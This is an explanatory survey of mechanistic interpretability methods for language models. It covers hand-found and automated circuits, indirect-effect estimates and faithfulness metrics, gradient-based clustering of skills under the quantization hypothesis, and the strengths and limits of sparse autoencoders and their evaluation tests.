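# Discovering causal circuits in language models without supervised datasets

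## Circuits, features and how causes are measured in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers specify how the model learns but not what it learns, so nobody can look up how a trained model makes a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the model's internal computations. They usually study circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right person's name.

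Researchers have found most circuits by choosing a behaviour and then writing examples that isolate it. This approach can only find mechanisms for behaviours somebody thought of in advance, and writing good examples is slow. Several newer methods start instead from unlabelled text, a single prompt, or the model's weights. They still rely on the causal tests from the older work.

### The parts of a transformer

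Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays available to all later layers unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

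Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which gives every earlier token a weight and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector at that position into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

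Because every output goes into one sum, a researcher can isolate a single head's contribution. The shared sum also makes it natural to treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, whose graph has 32,491 edges.

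### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a finer description. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. They trained a tiny network to represent five input features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

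Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. If features seldom occur together, the network can tolerate or filter out this noise. Larger spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A neuron is only one axis of the space, so when many feature directions share few axes, each neuron responds slightly to many features.

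Results from toy networks do not settle whether superposition occurs in large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. In practice, researchers have responded by looking for directions instead of neurons. In the work that follows, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that a dictionary method has learned and that is active on few inputs. The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few features.

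Researchers can test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations, or amplifying it, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the direction can influence the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model represents the concept only there. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, though other structures may also matter.

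### A circuit found by hand

The standard example of the supervised workflow is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates and chose as their metric the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The model averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They also used the templates to write contrasting sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no single plausible answer.

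With those materials they could begin ablating, that is, replacing a part's value to see what changes. There are three common choices of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the value to 0. This is simple but arbitrary, since later parts may depend on the usual average value as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
- Mean ablation substitutes an average over some reference set. It erases what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For that reason the team averaged over the three-name sentences: an average over the original ones would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which is just the information the task needs.
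- Counterfactual ablation substitutes the value that the same part took on a different input.

Activation patching uses these replacements to test causes. The experimenter runs the model on one input, overwrites an internal value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the metric. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that overwrites only what one part of the model passes to another along chosen routes. Starting at the output, they found three late heads whose replacement caused a large drop in the metric. These heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to, so the team called them name movers. One step further back, they found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and behind those, heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

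Two of the classes were unexpected. Some heads consistently push against the right answer, and others act as backups. When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Removing a part can therefore look harmless even when the intact model uses it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of work as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly until only the parts that matter remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automated the third step. It works from the output back towards the input and, at each edge, substitutes the activation from a contrasting prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold,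 ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. It was less dependable elsewhere. On indirect object identification, it missed the heads that lower the correct answer's score unless the threshold was very small, and its results changed with the metric and the choice of replacement values. People still had to supply the behaviour, prompts, contrasting prompts, metric, level of detail and threshold, and then work out what the remaining parts did.

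### Indirect effects and their estimates

The quantity behind all this patching is the indirect effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it for a metric $m$, an internal part with value $a$, and a pair of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value the part takes on the second input, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the part to that value directly. For example, the clean input could be "The teacher", the patch "The teachers", and the metric the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A neuron then has a large positive indirect effect if replacing its value on "The teacher" with its value on "The teachers" makes "are" much more likely relative to "is".

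Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every part, which becomes hopeless with millions of them. An attribution score estimates it instead. The cheapest version multiplies the gradient of the metric, meaning its rate of change with respect to the part, by the change in activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

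Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this score for every part at once. But it assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean value, and that can fail badly where the metric has levelled off. Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient at $N$ points on the way between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

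where $\alpha$ takes the values $0, 1/N, \dots, (N-1)/N$.

Suppose the metric equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 2.4, then stays at 2.4. The clean value of $a$ is 5 and the patch value is 0, so the true indirect effect is 0 − 2.4 = −2.4. The gradient at the clean value is 0, which makes the first-order estimate 0 × (0 − 5) = 0, so the part looks irrelevant. The gradients at five points, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.6 × (−5) = −3.0. With ten points, the estimate is −2.5.

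How much this matters in real models varies. Marks and colleagues found the first-order score accurate for most features, though too low in the earliest parts of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared scores for choosing edges in GPT-2 small, including a variant that averages gradients over blends of the two input texts and needs only about five steps. On subject–verb agreement, the first-order scores produced a useless circuit until it had 1,000 edges, but the averaged scores avoided this failure. On indirect object identification, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at around 0.6 of the model's performance, whereas those from true patching soon passed 0.8. Attribution scores are good enough for shortlisting parts of a model, but a causal claim about those parts needs a real ablation.

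### Faithfulness and completeness

Once there is a candidate circuit $C$, the usual test ablates everything outside it and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues put this as a ratio,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average metric for the full model, $m(C)$ the average when only the circuit runs normally, and $m(\emptyset)$ the average with every part ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. The ratio isn't strictly a percentage. A circuit that leaves out parts working against the answer might score 3.2, which gives 1.08.

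Comparing published figures takes some care because their baselines differ. Hanna and colleagues subtract the model's performance on the corrupted inputs. Wang and colleagues subtract nothing when they report that their circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. Their convention would turn the 0.8 above into 0.83. The figure also depends on the choice of ablation, and quite different circuits can pass the same test.

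A circuit can also score high on faithfulness without containing everything the model uses. If either of two identical routes is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Ablating either route alone changes nothing, so each has an indirect effect of zero. A circuit is complete if it leaves out no part that contributes to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measure completeness as the faithfulness of the complement, $M \setminus C$, which should be near 0. If the rest of the model scores 1.0 in the example above, its faithfulness is (1.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. With two redundant routes, the complement of a circuit containing only one would have a faithfulness of 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

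Wang and colleagues set a harder standard, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Their 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst subset found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore faithful but incomplete, even though it is one of the most carefully studied in the field.

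### How much a person has to supply

Supervision here means whatever a person must provide to isolate a behaviour. It can be ranked roughly from most to least.

| Degree of supervision | What a person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The correct category or answer for every example | Sentences marked with parts of speech |
| Contrasting pairs | Two inputs that differ in the one respect under study | "The teacher" and "The teachers" |
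| A chosen target output | One prompt and the output to explain | Why this prompt leads to "Mary" |
| An unlabelled set of examples of one task | Prompts that all call on one ability, with no answers or counterparts | A pile of addition problems |
| Raw text only | Ordinary text, with no behaviour picked out | Pages from the web |

The indirect object study and ACDC both depend on contrasting pairs of prompts, as do their faster successors. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, replaced ACDC's edge-by-edge search with an optimisation over all edges at once. The method could handle CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits that match the model's performance on a logic task with 0.04% of those edges. Automation made the search much faster, but the user still has to write a corrupted partner for each prompt, and so must know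 just as much before the search starts.

Without paired inputs, there is no second value to patch in, so Marks and colleagues set the part's value $a$ to zero. The indirect effect then becomes $m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$, and the first-order score becomes the gradient times $-a$. Zero is a more natural reference for a feature that is usually inactive than for an attention head, because later layers may rely on the head's average output.

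A single project can also use different degrees of supervision at different stages. Marks and colleagues learned their features from unlabelled text, used contrasting pairs to find circuits for subject–verb agreement, and elsewhere used clustering to choose the behaviours. "Unsupervised" may describe only one of those stages, so for each method one has to check who or what chose the behaviour and the examples, and what reference the ablation used.

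## Grouping predictions by their gradients

A researcher needs a behaviour to explain before looking for a circuit. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, quanta discovery from gradients (QDG), that tries to get a list of behaviours from the model itself, without anyone naming them beforehand. QDG takes thousands of tokens that a model predicts well in ordinary text and groups those for which the model seems to use the same internal mechanisms.

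### The quantization hypothesis

The method grew out of a theory about scaling laws. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of their size, yet particular abilities often appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn discrete units, which they called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. Their hypothesis has three parts:

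- A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness. A larger model gets further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

Suppose a random token needs the $k$th quantum with probability $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and lacking a quantum always costs the same extra loss on the tokens that need it. A model with the first $n$ quanta then pays only for the rest:

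$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after a model had learned everything. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the loss above $L_\infty$ falls as size to the power $-\alpha$. This curve is smooth because it is the sum of many small jumps. In Pythia, a suite of language models of different sizes from EleutherAI, the team measured an exponent of 0.083, so each doubling of size cut the loss by about 6%.

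They also built a dataset where this mechanism should operate. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each one, the model had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an odd or even sum. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss declined smoothly. So discrete skills can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, though it is unclear whether natural language has that structure.

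### From gradients to clusters

QDG needs a second assumption, about gradients. Here the gradient is that of a token's loss with respect to the model's weights, a list with one rate of change per weight. If a model uses the same module for two predictions, the weights in that module should have similar, nonzero gradients both times. If it uses different modules, the two gradients should overlap little. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat similar gradients as a sign of similar mechanisms, a proxy they themselves call crude. The algorithm has five steps:

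1. For each token $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the weights.
2. Divide $g_i$ by its length to get $\hat g_i$, which keeps only the direction.
3. For every pair of tokens, compute the cosine similarity $C_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$. It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Convert this to an angular similarity between 0 and 1, $\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$.
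5. Apply spectral clustering with a chosen number of clusters. This treats the tokens as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

In a model with only two weights, three tokens A, B and C might have gradients (3, 4), (8, 6) and (4, −3). Dividing each gradient by its length (5, 10 and 5) gives the normalised gradients (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6).

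| Pair | Cosine similarity | Angle | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 16.3° | 0.91 |
| A and C | 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.28 | 73.7° | 0.59 |

With two clusters, spectral clustering puts A and B together and leaves C alone. That split cuts links with a total strength of 1.09, compared with 1.41 for isolating A and 1.50 for isolating B. B's gradient was twice as long as the others, but normalising removed that difference. Perpendicular gradients have a similarity of 0.5. Unrelated gradients in a real model are often close to perpendicular, so similarities within a cluster have to be noticeably higher than about 0.5.

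### What the clusters contained

The main experiment used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. The researchers kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning that the model gave the correct token a probability above about 90%. They did this because there may be no mechanism to find where a model predicts badly, and because they expected easy predictions to be more likely to rest on a single skill. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are very common and QDG had grouped them poorly in early trials.

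They used 400 clusters, averaging 25 tokens each. Many of the clusters, though not all, showed a coherent behaviour. One contained various numbers, each continuing a number sequence. The team also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. In that model, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden", and a third contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

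Most of the Pythia clusters, however, involve predicting a single token. Michaud and colleagues concluded from reading them that the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction as well as the answer, but this is hard to judge by reading. The error signal behind each gradient starts from the correct token, so two predictions of the same token tend to have partly similar gradients even if the model computed them differently. The researchers excluded the gradients of the embedding and unembedding weights, which they thought might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. This should reduce the problem but can't remove it. A comparison with clusters based only on the answer and the few words before it would show how much the gradients add.

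### Cluster sizes and the scaling law

If the theory holds and QDG finds real quanta, cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta's frequencies. With an exponent of 0.083 for model size, a plot of log cluster size against log rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The team didn't know the right number of clusters, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope of the envelope around the resulting curves, which was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the result "(very roughly)" compatible with the theory.

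This is a weak test. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.24$, nearly three times the measured 0.083, and would mean that doubling a model's size cuts its reducible loss by 15%. The uncertainty alone is more than twice the measured value. QDG gave a slope of about −1.1 on the researchers' own parity task, where the true slope was −1.4. If the clustering flattened the language result in the same way, the real slope is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

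Another problem is that the cluster sizes describe a small model's easiest predictions, because QDG clustered only tokens with almost no loss. The average loss that a scaling law describes comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, as the same paper shows.

### Whether skills are discrete

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. When they compared the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved over several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. If their hypothesis is right, most predictions in natural text are polygenic. But tokens would also improve gradually if learning were continuous, and some of the sudden drops in loss could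 be noise, since the comparison had only one training run per model size.

Artificial tasks give the hypothesis more support. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks. The losses on individual tasks collapsed at different times, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as a typical single collapse. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first. However, the paper drops the original assumption that quanta are independent. It defines a quantum's priority as $p/\kappa$, where $p$ is the share of examples that need it and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. For instance, a network that can already square numbers learns $x^8$ more easily.

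In one experiment, they changed only how often composite tasks appeared in the training data relative to their simpler component tasks. At a ratio of 1.1, the network learned the simpler tasks first. At a ratio of 5, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently through shortcuts. If this carries over to language models, an ability may have no single list of quanta, because the quanta depend on the training data.

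There is also evidence that real language models learn abilities in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked the performance of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks during training. The tasks included copying a word, or turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. Abilities appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and combined tasks were usually learned after their components. This fits the idea of a shared sequence but is little evidence that abilities are learned in discrete steps. The researchers designed the tasks themselves and dated each ability to the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy, a threshold that a model can cross even if it improves gradually. The agreement between models also disappeared when the threshold was set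 relative to each model's best score.

Even a sudden improvement may have a gradual cause. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built internal features while they still performed poorly, then abruptly mastered the whole task.

A smooth scaling law does not by itself favour discrete skills over other explanations. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes one part of the loss to interference between features in superposition and another to averaging across layers. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps discrete skills but changes the account of how models learn them, because the original theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The original theory also treats model size and data as separate limits on the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) blends the two limits, so the benefit of a larger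 model depends on the amount of unique data.

### Letting one prediction belong to several groups

Even if quanta exist, QDG struggles with predictions that require several skills, because it puts each token in exactly one cluster. To produce the tens digit of 247 + 385, a model has to add 4 and 8 and also carry a 1 from the units. The token's cluster can represent one of these skills or their combination, but QDG can't put the token in one cluster with other tens digits and in another with other carries.

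Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed this by following each token's loss through training and dividing every change among directions in the space of weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the token's loss at one checkpoint and $d$ the change in the weights by the next. The share of the loss change that belongs to a direction $b$, a vector of length 1, is approximately

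$$(b \cdot g)\,(b \cdot d)$$

which is the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along $b$. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It then clusters the tokens separately for each direction, so one token can join several groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but missed carrying. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. This comparison somewhat favors POLCA, which produces a set of clusters for every direction and so has more chances to find one with a high share. The comparison also left out QDG, so it doesn't show that POLCA is better than QDG. On a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the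 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. POLCA would be difficult to apply to larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints from training and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, instead start from a trained model. They learn a set of directions in weight space so that the gradient for any one input is approximately the sum of a few of them. They take the gradient of the difference between the model's output on that input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, so the method doesn't use the correct next token.

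Researchers can also test a direction in weight space by moving the weights along it. In toy networks, this mainly changed the outputs for inputs that relied on that direction. The evidence from language models is much weaker. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 directions, and many had recognisable top examples, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and the team judged these directions by their examples, without intervening on the weights as they had in the toy networks.

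### From a cluster to a circuit

QDG outputs a list of examples. A gradient measures how the loss would change if the weights changed slightly. Michaud and colleagues ran no ablations to check whether the predictions in a cluster share a circuit. They offered the clusters as skills for others to study, and Marks and colleagues later used such clusters as starting points for finding circuits.

The computation required also limits the list of behaviours. Each gradient has about as many entries as the model has weights, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, the similarity matrix took a few hours on one A100 graphics processor. A sample of that size would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Some later methods cluster attribution scores for a model's parts instead of weight gradients.

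## Learning features from unlabelled text with sparse autoencoders

QDG assigns each prediction to exactly one group. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation as a sum of several features, so a verb in a contract could share one feature with other verbs and another with other legal terms. The SAE learns these features from the activations a model produces on ordinary text, without labels, contrasting pairs or a chosen behaviour. People still choose the text, the layer and the number of features. They must also check whether the features correspond to anything the model uses, which has proved harder than training the SAE.

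### Training an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature. The decoder holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of strengths, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, the $b$ terms are learned constants, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. There are usually far more features than dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

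The original training objective balances accuracy against sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Every direction has length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

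The L1 penalty also makes active features too weak. Suppose one feature would match an activation exactly at strength 2.0, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss (squared error plus penalty) is 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 at that strength, but only 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76 at strength 1.8, so training produces a reconstruction that is slightly too small. Newer variants avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

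### Why the cheapest description can mislead

Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and has to reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6). It can use the first two directions at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for an L1 penalty of 2.8. It can also use the third alone at strength 2.0, because 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both reconstructions are exact, so the SAE favours the second, which has the smaller penalty of 2.0. No exact reconstruction can have a penalty below the length of the activation, which is also 2.0, and only a feature that points in the same direction as the activation reaches this minimum. TopK has a similar bias, because using one feature instead of two leaves another of the $k$ places free.

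An SAE therefore achieves a lower loss by giving a common combination its own feature. But the model may have computed the two coordinates separately, and later layers may use them separately. The activation would be (1.2, 1.6) either way, and the SAE's only input is the activation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every object, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine features can instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser even if the network doesn't process blue squares differently from other blue objects. To find out which dictionary matches the model's computation, researchers have to intervene on the features and observe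 the effect on later layers.

### Labelling features from text

In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*) and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) brought SAEs to prominence. They trained SAEs on small transformers and found features with recognisable meanings, including some for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By mid-2024, Templeton, Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues had trained them on GPT-4.

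Features have no labels after training, so researchers label each one by reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they share. A large SAE has too many features for people to do this by hand, so a language model usually does it. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then saw only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, and random guessing would give 0.5.

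This score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, but it can be too high when the description is too broad. The 50 passages that don't activate the feature are random, so "legal language" would score well for a feature that responds only to a single phrase in contracts. The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature.

### Reconstruction error and feature splitting

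No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Leask and colleagues measured what was lost with eight SAEs of different sizes, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Four of them show the trend:

| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
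| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows loss recovered. Replacing the activations with zeros greatly increases the model's prediction loss, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction increases it less. Loss recovered is the share of the first increase that the reconstruction avoids. Because zeroing a whole layer ruins the predictions, the 2% that isn't recovered can still be a substantial loss. The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest but still leaves 42% of the smallest one's error, and the final doubling reduced the error by only 0.07. Anyone who builds a circuit from SAE features has to account for this error, because the model may be using the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

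Larger dictionaries also split some features into several and add features that smaller ones miss. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. To test whether larger SAEs do more than split features, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. When a feature resembled one already there, the reconstruction usually got worse because the same information was counted twice. When it did not, the reconstruction usually improved, so the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

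Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in smaller SAEs, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To break such features down, the team trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. It described the direction for Albert Einstein with features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given such a description, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

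Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised choosing a size to suit the task. They have strong evidence that smaller dictionaries miss some features, but weaker evidence that features are composites. A meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse descriptions, which may not match how the model builds its representation of Einstein, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

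### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably the case in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not indicate which had recovered more directions. They recovered mainly the most common directions.

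For Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose learning was restricted. One kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder direction move only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). If standard tests detect real features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these baselines.

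The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 79% of the variance against 85% and scoring 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90. Another test measured whether changing a few features could make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. On this editing test, soft-frozen SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones.

But a soft-frozen direction is far from random. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, whereas a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point, which leaves much room for learning. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner comparison, and it did clearly worse than ordinary SAEs on two tests. It explained 58% of the variance, and it scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.72–0.74.

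The third test, sparse probing, looks for the one feature that best separates labelled examples of a concept from the rest, such as positive reviews from negative ones. The SAE with the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail, and the numbers support that reading.

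Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random ones, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. To score 100 features per SAE, they gave a language model each feature's description and passages with highlighted words, and asked whether those words had activated the feature. Scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, particularly with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

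One explanation suggested by that control is that a random network still turns a given word into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can find those vectors. In a version of Pythia-6.9B that kept only its trained embeddings and unembeddings, one feature was active on the word "tasks" and received a label about jobs and responsibilities. The label is accurate, but the feature reflects the input text rather than anything learned by the randomised layers.

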